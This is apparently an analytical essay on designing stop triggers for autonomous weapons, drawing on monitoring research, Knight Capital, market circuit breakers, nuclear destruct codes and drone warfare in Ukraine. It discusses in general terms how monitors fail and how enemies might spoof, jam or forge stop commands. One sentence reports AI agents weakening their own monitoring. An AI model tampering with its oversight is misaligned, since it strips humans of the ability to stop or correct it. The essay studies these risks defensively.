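Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, let evidence build up before raising an alarm. Their monitor is for self-driving cars, which predict where nearby vehicles will go and can soon see where they actually went. It compares recent prediction errors with the normal pattern and updates a running score:

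*new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + deviation from normal − a small allowance)*

An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. The score soon forgets an isolated bad prediction, but a run of them adds up.

Raising the threshold makes the monitor slower but reduces false alarms. Guo and Su show, using earlier theory, that the worst-case average delay grows roughly linearly with the threshold, while the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially. A designer who can accept a little more delay can therefore remove most false alarms.

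To imitate hazards such as snow or a failing sensor, Guo and Su shifted recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction error. They then set each monitor to detect 95% of the altered cases and measured how many normal cases it wrongly flagged:

| Driving data | Guo and Su's monitor | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 24% | 36% |
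| Mixed city traffic | 31% | 43% |
| Dense, unstructured city traffic | 39% | 51% |

The researchers made the changes subtle on purpose, and larger ones would be easier to detect. Even so, a monitor that flags a quarter of normal cases on a highway, its easiest setting, is not fit to stop a weapon by itself. It might still be useful for alerting an operator. (The percentages are shares of test cases, so they cannot be read as false alarms per hour.)

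Guo and Su also warn that when software fails in this way, its predictions often still look plausible despite being much less accurate, and its stated uncertainty does not rise. A self-trigger that relied on the software's confidence would miss these failures. Guo and Su's monitor avoids this problem by checking predictions against what happened, but targeting software seldom gets such prompt feedback. For example, operators may learn whether a truck was military only after the strike, if ever.

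### Why the monitor should be separate

A self-trigger is usually cheaper than a supervisory trigger and can use all the system's data, including internal values that an outside monitor may not have access to. But if the program that steers a munition also runs its timer, a crash in that program may stop the timer too.

A supervisory trigger with its own processor and power supply keeps working if the main system crashes, and is harder for the main software to tamper with. Developers have reported AI agents weakening their own monitoring, which supports using a simple monitor of the kind Milo Medin proposed and placing it where the main software cannot alter it.

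A monitor on separate hardware can still miss the main system's mistakes if the two share a sensor. Suppose the main software misidentifies one truck in 100, and the monitor misses one in 20 of those mistakes. If the monitor's misses are independent of what caused the mistake, one truck in 2,000 is misidentified without the monitor catching it. Now suppose that half of the mistakes come from dirt on a camera lens that both rely on, and that the monitor misses all of these. The uncaught mistakes rise to about one truck in 190, more than ten times as many, even though the monitor still catches 19 in 20 mistakes when the lens is clean.

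A shared model causes the same problem. Two programs that learned from the same images may both have learned to treat any truck with a canvas cover as military, even if each has its own camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults and to faults that affect every copy at once, both of which are common in learned software. It suggests using different algorithms or types of sensor. *GURU* cites research on digital control systems in nuclear engineering, where software faults shared by identical copies were the main worry and diverse design was the established defence.

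A drawback of using monitors that work differently from the main software is that their results will conflict with its results more often. Each conflict either triggers a stop, which may be unnecessary, or has to be resolved by someone.

### Why most stops may be false

Even a good monitor will produce mostly false stops if real faults are rare. Suppose 200 drones fly for ten hours each, a total of 2,000 flying hours. A real fault occurs once per 10,000 hours, and the monitor detects 95% of faults and raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. On average, the operation will have 0.2 real faults, and the monitor will catch 0.19 of them and raise two false alarms. If every alarm stops a drone, about 91% of the stops (2 out of 2.19) are false.

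The result changes when faults become common:

| Real faults | Expected faults | Correct stops | Missed stops | False stops | Share of stops that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 hours | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 2 | 91% |
| One per 1,000 hours | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 51% |
| One per 100 hours | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 10% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. When faults are rare, better detection barely reduces the share of stops that are false, which would still be 91% with perfect detection. Reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 hours would lower it to 51%.

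A monitor can be worth keeping even when a high share of its stops are false. In the first row, about ten drones stop needlessly for every one that stops correctly. Keeping the monitor still makes sense if a missed stop would do far more harm than ten false ones.

The averages also don't show that faults may occur together. All 200 drones probably run the same software, so a bad update could make them all faulty at once. Nearly all the stops would then be correct, but operators used to false stops might be slow to believe it. False alarms can occur together too. If one monitor flags a dust storm as unfamiliar, they all will, which could ground the fleet although nothing is wrong with the drones.

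Estimating the detection rate is difficult when faults are this rare. At one fault per 10,000 hours, engineers would need about a million flying hours to observe 100 of them, so they have to introduce faults deliberately. The 95% detection rate applies only to the kinds of fault they thought to introduce.

### Why "unintended behaviour" is harder to encode than a boundary

Dario and colleagues write that conventional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and can define the hazards in advance. A boundary on a map meets both conditions, but the "unintended behaviour" in the Pentagon's governability principle may meet neither, because it depends on what people intended.

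Suppose a surveillance drone leaves its patrol route to follow a truck. It is working properly if its commander wanted it to pursue suspicious vehicles, but it has failed if the commander wanted continuous coverage of the road. The drone's position, speed and camera images are the same in both cases, so no sensor can distinguish them. A program could do so only if someone expressed the commander's intention in a form it could check.

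Researchers can do this for simple missions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most runtime assurance focuses on the vehicle's physical safety, such as avoiding collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command still allows the vehicle to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. This is an advance, but it breaks the intention down into several boundaries.

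That is much harder for a task such as identifying military trucks. Dario and colleagues note that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions a system will face. If they could write a complete rule for telling military trucks from civilian ones, they could use that rule instead of training software on examples. Breaking Defense also noted, in discussing the Defense Innovation Board's draft, that unintended consequences are by definition difficult to predict.

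Designers can still set limits on symptoms of a fault. If a targeting program normally recommends five targets an hour, a monitor could halt it at twenty. That would stop a program whose fault makes it recommend too many targets. But it would also stop a properly working program during an enemy offensive, and it would not stop a program that recommends five wrong targets an hour.

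## Can a human operator stop a fast system in time?

A person usually needs several seconds to stop a system, and a fast weapon may attack several more times in those seconds. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* reports that the Defense Innovation Board's public debate about the off switch seemed to be mainly about this problem. If people always had to be able to intervene, weapons might have to operate slowly enough to allow it, which in many cases would defeat the purpose of having the weapons.

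### Where the seconds go

A human trigger involves five delays. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and decide to stop the system. The command then has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to carry it out. Suppose an automated launcher starts to mistake civilian trucks for military ones and fires at another truck every two seconds. With some purely illustrative times, a stop might go like this:

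| Step | Time taken | Time since the first wrong shot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Understand that the launcher is choosing the wrong trucks | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Decide to stop it | 2 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Send the command | 1 second | 12 seconds |
| Launcher carries out the command | 1 second | 13 seconds |

The launcher fires again after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds, so it makes six more wrong attacks before it stops. An automatic trigger that did everything in 0.2 seconds would stop the launcher before its second shot.

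Better radios would hardly help the operator. Even if sending and carrying out the command took no time, the stop would still take 11 seconds, and the launcher would fire five extra shots instead of six. An alarm that let the operator notice the problem in one second instead of five would reduce the extra shots to four. To prevent all of them, the operator would have to finish all five steps in under two seconds, which leaves almost no time to find out what is wrong.

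The 0.2-second figure assumes that a monitor detects the error on the first wrong shot. A monitor that accumulates evidence, like Guo and Su's, is slower. If it needs three wrong shots before it triggers a stop, the launcher makes two more attacks after the first.

### When the delay does not matter

A surveillance drone that drifts off course at 20 metres per second travels 260 metres in 13 seconds, which is far enough to cross a hostile border 200 metres away. If the border is five kilometres away, the operator has more than four minutes to stop the drone.

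Reaction time doesn't matter when an attack is planned hours ahead. If targeting software recommends a building at 8 a.m. for a strike at 2 p.m., people have six hours to reject the recommendation. If they fail to reject a mistaken recommendation, it will be because nobody checked it properly.

The time available can also change during a single flight. An operator has plenty of time to call off a loitering munition while it circles for an hour, but not after it begins a ten-second dive.

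### Waiting for a fault that almost never comes

These delays apply only if the operator is watching, and it is hard to stay ready for a rare fault. At the fault rate of one per 10,000 flying hours used earlier, someone who watched a single drone for eight hours a day would see a real fault about once in 1,250 shifts, or roughly once in five years of work.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris for the finding that operators who only monitor a system notice its failures later. The paper covers software made of AI agents, which pursue goals, use tools and pass tasks to one another. The Pentagon launched such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026 to scan intelligence continuously and present options to commanders.

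Richard and colleagues conclude from a review of 240 documented testing practices that such agents make supervision harder. Operators cannot easily see how the agents work, and their understanding goes out of date as the agents change. Delegation between agents also speeds up the work, which leaves less time to catch a failure before it has consequences. The researchers warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. Their conclusion rests more on reasoning than on measurement, because they did not assess supervision itself, which requires experiments on people.

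### One person, many drones

According to *GURU*, US civil rules normally allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time, and the military norm was at least one operator per aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried having one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft and, in another programme, considered teams of up to 250 robots. The aim is for people to set goals and limits, authorise actions and deal with exceptions, while the aircraft handle whatever must happen quickly.

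An operator who watches several systems takes longer to notice a fault in any one of them. If an operator checks ten drones in turn for five seconds each, a fault that starts just after the operator looks away from a drone will go unseen for 45 seconds, and the average wait is about 20 seconds. Ten launchers like the one above could do a great deal of damage in that time. An alarm would direct the operator to the right drone, but if most alarms are false, the operator would also spend time checking drones that have no fault.

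In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of a group whose size changes. They showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip, and at the end the volunteers reported its colour and rated their mental effort.

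Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Compared with when the group stayed the same size, people did worse when it grew by eight or more and better when it shrank by that much. An operator might face such an increase when taking over a colleague's drones in an emergency, when a stop is also more likely to be necessary. After a small reduction, people tended to rate their mental effort at least as high as when the group had already been at the smaller size, although several said reductions felt easier.

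The evidence on large jumps comes from only 18 online volunteers, who were not trained operators. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a lost drone. They used the task to measure how much a person can keep track of. They expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and solving unfamiliar problems.

Software that advises the operator may not greatly increase the number of drones one person can manage. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed on average that they could manage 7.54 drones with such software and 6.83 without it. Their actual performance may differ from these estimates. The software also gave them extra tasks.

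### Trusting the machine too much

An attentive operator may still trust the system over their own doubts. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, and killed three people. The Patriot's automated tracking and identification had failed, and its crews routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

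Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow a machine's advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with some or all of the aircraft's identifying features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

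Participants who were least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. This rose to 29% as familiarity increased, then fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. People who were better at the task switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice.

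These rates may understate how readily people defer to advice that contradicts them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it must have agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants switched answers 23% of the time overall. If hardly anyone switched after advice that agreed with them, then people switched nearly half the time when the advice contradicted them.

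The advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake, and the experiment measures reliance rather than error. The participants were members of the public, but Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The results suggest two risks when an operator must decide whether to stop a weapon. An operator who suspects that a truck is civilian may let the attack continue because the screen labels it hostile. The same operator may also respond to a false alarm by halting a drone that is working properly.

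### What people can do better

People can notice that the whole situation has changed, even in ways no designer anticipated. Suppose an operator hears on the radio that a ceasefire has just begun. The munition's sensors read exactly as they did before and it is within all its limits, but the operator knows that the attack must not go ahead. An operator might also recognise that the line of vehicles below is a funeral procession. Engineers could write a check for either case, but only if they thought of it in advance.

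In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where little can confuse their sensors. But a child crouching by a city street might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from context and behaviour.

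The incident behind the essay complicates this view. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos's snipers, machine-gun team and radio intercepts all placed the enemy in the same direction. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Human judgement failed because every source agreed and nothing prompted a second look. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but still wants a person to make the decision.

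Ramos's experience is a good reason to believe that people can read context, but it does not show how often they read it correctly. This judgement also takes time and a clear view of the situation. In the launcher example, the operator makes it while working out what the problem is and deciding what to do, so an operator who is told to react faster has less time for the judgement that people do best.

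### When both sides are automated

Automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. Suppose two missile batteries each answer an attack after two seconds by firing twice as many missiles as they received. One battery fires a single missile by mistake. The other replies with two, the first with four, and after 12 seconds a battery is firing 64. An operator who needs 13 seconds would still be a second too late to prevent that salvo, although both batteries have done exactly what their designers intended. (Real missiles take longer to arrive, but automated cyberattacks might come closer to this pace.)

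The Defense Innovation Board recommended safeguards for AI weapons that foreseeably risk unintentionally escalating a conflict. It suggested modelling the safeguards on stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. According to Brookings, the military equivalents the board proposed were limits on the type or amount of force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and layers of authorisation. If each battery in the example could fire only four missiles before a person had to approve more, the exchange would end after eight missiles instead of growing to 127 in 12 seconds.

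A limit on one side would also help. If only the second battery had it, the exchange would end after 13 missiles, because the first battery would have nothing left to react to. But nine of those missiles would be aimed at the side with the limit. If the other side were carrying out a planned attack instead of reacting, it would keep firing.

How likely this is in war is still largely conjecture. Financial markets offer better data, because computers there have long reacted to each other at high speed and regulators have investigated what went wrong.

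### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty trading software. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, which the new setup switched on by accident. An earlier change had disabled the function's check for whether a customer's order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. It made some 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

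Slow reflexes were not the main problem. The average loss was about $10 million a minute, so an operator who had disconnected the system after 13 seconds would have limited the damage to little more than $2 million. Knight's staff took about 200 times as long, and the SEC's account shows where much of the time went:

- **Noticing.** Before the market opened, the system sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Senior staff did notice a large build-up of shares when the market opened.
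- **Understanding.** The account in question collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
- **Deciding.** Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt at a repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers send faulty orders too.

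An automatic trigger would have been very effective here. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a cut-off at the existing limit would have acted in about a second. It would only have had to add up the positions in the account, without identifying the fault. The case also suggests that a human trigger could be improved simply by telling operators in advance to stop the system before looking for the cause.

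### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

Three years later, automatic stops themselves came under suspicion. American exchanges had introduced a new kind of trading halt after the "flash crash" of May 2010. As Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, if the best available price for a share or fund stayed at a set limit for more than 15 seconds, all trading in it paused for at least five minutes. For the most heavily traded securities, the limit was 10% above or below a recent price in the first 15 minutes of trading and 5% for most of the rest of the day.

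On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as the market opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) puts the number of halts at 1,278. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares, and 220 were in other securities. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt at all, so many of the rest halted repeatedly. In a sample of 462 funds, figures attached to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) show that 90 halted. Fifty funds halted more than four times, and one halted 11 times. (The memo's summary says that 90 funds did *not* halt, which appears to be a slip.)

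Some halts held back the recovery, since a rule triggered by any large price movement will also stop a return to normal. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of the halts came while prices were recovering. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the SEC's staff found that one exchange's own narrow price limits restricted how quickly funds could rebound after a halt and may have caused further delays.

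A separate halt for the whole market would have been triggered by a 7% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It did not happen, possibly because of stale data. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, many shares had not yet opened on their main exchange, so the index still used their prices from the previous trading day. It showed a fall of 5.2%, while live prices implied about 8%. That morning there were therefore hundreds of halts that arguably did harm, while a market-wide halt that apparently should have happened did not.

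The halts did not start the disorder. Gerig and Murphy trace the price swings in funds to a rush of trading and too few standing offers to buy and sell. Nobody can rerun the morning without the halts, so it is unclear whether they did more harm than good. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, thought the halts had worked but that the exchanges had not coordinated how trading restarted.

The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) changed the rules for restarting trading in a halted security. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the security's main exchange had not reopened it. Under the amendment, they must wait for the main exchange unless it has a technical failure, and nobody may resume trading without price limits in place. The exchanges expected the change to reduce repeat halts. The equivalent issue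 for weapons is who has the authority to restart them, which most military texts leave open.

### Why there is no circuit breaker for a war

A market differs from a war mainly in having one authority that can stop both sides. When trading in a fund pauses, the pause applies to every buyer, seller and American exchange at once, so nobody gains an advantage by carrying on. In a war, a commander who halts one side's weapons leaves the other side free to fire, which is a strong reason not to halt them.

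Opposing states could agree on limits in advance, but each would have to trust that the other had built them into its weapons. Everyone in a market can also check the price, whereas two armies may disagree about who fired first and whether an attack was an accident. A missile strike cannot be undone, while exchanges can cancel some plainly mistaken trades.

The parallel is stronger for a fault within one army's own system. Knight could have stopped its software without anyone else's consent, and an army can do the same with a faulty launcher.

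### Does speed settle the question?

Speed is a very strong reason to use automatic triggers when the harm takes seconds and a simple measurement reveals the fault, because no training would enable a person to match a one-second cut-off. A launcher that fires more missiles than its limit allows is a good example, and so was Knight's account.

But an automatic trigger can stop the launcher quickly only if it detects the fault. Suppose the launcher has 20 missiles, and its monitor either stops it right after the first wrong shot or never detects the fault. If the monitor misses the fault, the launcher fires its other 19 missiles, whereas an operator who always notices the fault allows six more shots. A monitor that detects half of such faults allows 9.5 more wrong shots on average, and it has to detect more than about 68% of them to do better than the operator. Real operators sometimes miss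 faults, which lowers that threshold, but even a modest detection rate may be hard to achieve when the fault is misidentifying trucks.

Speed also makes a false stop more dangerous. If an automatic monitor wrongly shuts down a warship's defences when a missile is 10 seconds away, an operator who needs 13 seconds to notice and reverse the mistake will be too late. So if people are too slow to control missile defences, that is a reason to automate the defences, but not necessarily to let software switch them off.

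Finally, how fast a weapon fires is partly a choice. Missile defences have to be fast because the incoming missiles are. A launcher attacking parked trucks usually doesn't need to be, so its commander could make it wait 15 seconds between shots. The operator in the example, who needs 13 seconds, could then stop it before it fired again.

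## Can an enemy cause or prevent a stop?

An enemy can try to cause a stop or prevent one. A false stop takes a working weapon out of the fight without the enemy having to destroy it. Preventing a needed stop leaves a faulty weapon running, which helps the enemy if, for example, a launcher has begun firing at its own side's trucks. Gallego warned that adversaries might even provoke such incidents so that American forces lose access to bases abroad.

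States do look for ways to stop each other's weapons. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, reported that senior US officials were considering cyberattacks to disable enemy missiles before launch. Each trigger has its own weak points:

| Trigger | Ways to cause a false stop | Ways to prevent a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Forge a stop command, or deceive the operator into sending one | Cut the link, or deceive the operator into thinking all is well |
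| Self-trigger | Jam the link so that lost-link behaviour begins, or feed the sensors readings that cross a limit | Feed the sensors readings that stay within the limits |
| Supervisory | Feed the monitor abnormal readings, or tamper with it | Feed the monitor normal readings, or disable it |

### Jamming can prevent one stop and cause another

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. In the earlier example of two allies' munitions over a radar site, an enemy could block the links by jamming them, just as the ridge did. If an ambulance drove up, nobody could call off the munitions that carry on without a signal, so the jamming would prevent a stop. The munitions that deactivate themselves would spare the ambulance but also fail to hit the radar.

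Neither trigger is safer in general, because jamming that blocks a human's stop command can also set off an automatic stop for loss of link. A commander who cannot accept losing the attack will want a munition that carries on when jammed, while one who cannot accept an unsupervised attack will want a munition that stops. A longer countdown before the automatic stop forces the enemy to jam for longer, but also lengthens the time in which nobody can recall the munition.

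Jamming affects only triggers that depend on an outside signal, so a timer that ends the attack after twenty minutes works just as well without a link. Jamming can also come from friendly forces. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) lists tools that prevent friendly interference as a priority for electronic warfare.

### False readings

Many drones work out their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can imitate. A false position can make a munition stop because it appears to have left its permitted area when it is still inside. It can also hide that the munition has strayed over a town. A separate monitor does not help if it uses the same receiver.

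An enemy can set off a monitor that detects unfamiliar data by showing it anything unusual enough, without having to make a military truck look convincingly civilian. Preventing a stop is harder, because the scene has to look ordinary to the monitor and still mislead the main software. A stricter monitor misses fewer faults but is easier for an enemy to set off.

False-alarm rates from testing are a poor guide to how often a system will stop in combat. One false alarm per 1,000 flying hours may be tolerable when alarms come at random, but an enemy will try to cause one during an attack.

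An enemy can also stop many drones at once if they all run the same monitor. If each of 200 drones had an independent 1% chance of an accidental false stop during an attack, about two would stop. But a single trick that sets off the shared monitor could stop all 200, so an enemy would have good reason to put a great deal of effort into finding one.

An enemy that captures a weapon can more easily find out how to cause or prevent a stop. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. If a drone stored its monitor in the same way, an enemy could learn the monitor's limits from the wreckage too.

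### Impersonating or deceiving the operator

Without jamming anything, an enemy who can forge commands can halt the weapon by sending a stop command, and could undo a genuine stop by sending a command to resume.

An enemy can also deceive the operator rather than attack the link. It might park a vehicle that looks civilian beside a real target so that the operator aborts the strike, or use decoys to draw the attack elsewhere. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it needs constant retraining as the enemy's methods change. If the software is fooled, an operator who relies on it may be fooled too.

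People can sometimes reject false information because it makes no sense. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a case from 1983, when a new Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because an attack with only five missiles would have been illogical. A malfunction caused the false report, but the same reasoning could expose an enemy's trick.

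Strict procedures leave less room for such judgement. A rule that operators stop first and investigate later would have helped Knight Capital, but an enemy who knew the rule could cause a stop just by faking a fault. Two hundred operators following the same rule could then be almost as easy to trick as 200 copies of the same monitor.

### Nuclear missiles that nobody can recall

Fear that an enemy could trigger a stop has shaped nuclear missiles for decades. Test missiles, like space rockets, usually carry a destruct system, but operational missiles do not. Allen and Levin (2024) write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate a nuclear missile after launch, and that this was a deliberate choice, made out of concern that hostile radio signals could disable the weapons in flight. General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, objected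 that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon.

The physicist Sherman Frankel thought this objection had a technical answer. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any nuclear weapon launched by accident or without authority. The United States had never built the means to do so. Frankel proposed a system that would work like this:

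1. Satellites, radar or sensors near the silo detect a launch and report it to a control centre.
2. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether this one was unauthorised.
3. The control centre sends a destruct code to the missile, normally by satellite.
4. An explosion destroys the warhead, preferably far above the earth.
5. The threatened country, which has received the missile's position and path, confirms the destruction for itself.

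Quietly disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the threatened country might not believe it and might retaliate.

Frankel considered several ways in which an enemy might get hold of the destruct code:

- **Guessing.** A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted no more than 100 attempts, the chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 43 million.
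- **Interception.** The code is a random number that the missile's owners change periodically. They encrypt each new code with a key that they use only once, so an eavesdropper learns nothing useful.
- **Espionage.** Separate centres hold the codes for different missiles, so one spy cannot disarm the whole force. The owners can also split each code between centres.

Frankel admitted that nobody could eliminate the risk of espionage, and quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy as saying that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". He therefore proposed a final safeguard, a second code that would disable the destruct system. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on a nuclear attack, they could send this code, and the missiles would ignore even a genuine destruct command. Nobody could switch the destruct system back on remotely.

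The disable code addresses the worry about authorised attacks well, but using it gives up the ability to abort. The system would still protect against an accidental or rogue launch, but a person who launched a missile without permission could make the launch irreversible if they also had the disable code. Frankel suggested keeping those codes high in the chain of command.

A harder case is a launch ordered on a warning that turns out to be false. Frankel would not send the disable code in that case, giving leaders about 20 more minutes to discover the mistake. But an enemy who had stolen the destruct codes could also use them in that time. Frankel acknowledged the argument that a president who could call missiles back might be more willing to launch them as a bluff, although he thought history made this unlikely.

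The idea has come back several times. Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that former Senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles. Allen and Levin argue that much better radio security now makes a one-way abort link practical, with codes set immediately before launch. Their case depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics. This is a substantial assumption, because the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the possible causes of failure.

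### Always and never

This dispute stems from a conflict that Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call the "always-never dilemma". Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without authority. Many measures that help with one aim make the other harder. An abort system limits the damage if a weapon is used by accident or without authority, but it also gives an enemy a possible way to stop an authorized attack.

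The military has often put "always" first. Anderson's chapter repeats a claim by Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist, that Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, though others dispute which code this was. "Always" is also easier to measure. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command tests how likely crews are to receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Exercises cannot show the likelihood of a rogue launch in the same way, because there are no rogue launches to count.

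Frankel thought many people would conclude, looking back, that an unauthorised launch had been about as likely during the Cold War as an authorised one. If so, it was a mistake to protect only against weapons failing to launch when ordered. But he had not calculated these likelihoods, and someone who thinks an unauthorised launch was far less likely could reasonably reject his system.

The argument against an abort is weaker for conventional munitions than for nuclear missiles. An enemy who could stop a country's nuclear missiles might remove its ability to retaliate, whereas stopping one loitering munition saves one target. But if thousands of munitions accept the same stop code, an enemy who steals it could stop them all.

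### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have responded to jamming by having drones carry out parts of the attack themselves. In an early case, a Ukrainian test in 2024, ten drones that chose their own targets killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Such attacks remained unusual. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop AI drones, partly to get past jamming.

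The more common change is "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target, and software follows it and steers the drone until impact. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains that this lets a drone complete its attack after losing video and commands. One such drone, the Hornet, can lose its satellite link during a steep dive or sharp turn even without jamming.

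A CSIS report estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20% to about 70–80% (reported in Breaking Defense, 2025). Some of this gain comes from making up for unskilled pilots rather than from defeating jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said that only AI assistance had made it possible to strike an apparent Russian tank at a range of 20 kilometres.

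With target lock, a human still chooses the target but is less able to stop the attack. When pilots flew drones by hand all the way to the target, jamming often made them miss. Jamming the link no longer stops a drone with target lock, but once the link fails, the operator can't stop it either. If civilians then approach the target in the last few seconds, only the drone's own software could break off the attack. Designers could program it to do so whenever the link fails, but that would make jamming effective again.

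People still choose the targets in most cases. In March 2026, KSE Institute described military AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones by hand and neural networks steered the last stretch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an exception from July 2026, when a Russian drone with no link to an operator, programmed to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, failed to clear a building and killed three civilians. Neither jamming nor anyone on the Russian side could have stopped it.

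Armies can also counter jamming without making drones autonomous. A fibre-optic drone trails a cable that carries its operator's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the operator can still abort. These drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable limits their range. For long-range attacks, Russia has used mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes these networks as a means of striking Kyiv precisely. Both methods let a human trigger a stop, though that may not be why the armies chose them.

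### Jammed drones over Kyiv

Attacks on Kyiv in December 2026 show what may happen when jamming does not put a drone into a safe state. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that one jamming "dome" blocks satellite navigation on Russian Shahed attack drones and another disrupts those under radio control. Drones with autonomous guidance still get through, and he said they now hit the city practically "at random". The attacks on 2 December killed at least nine people, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

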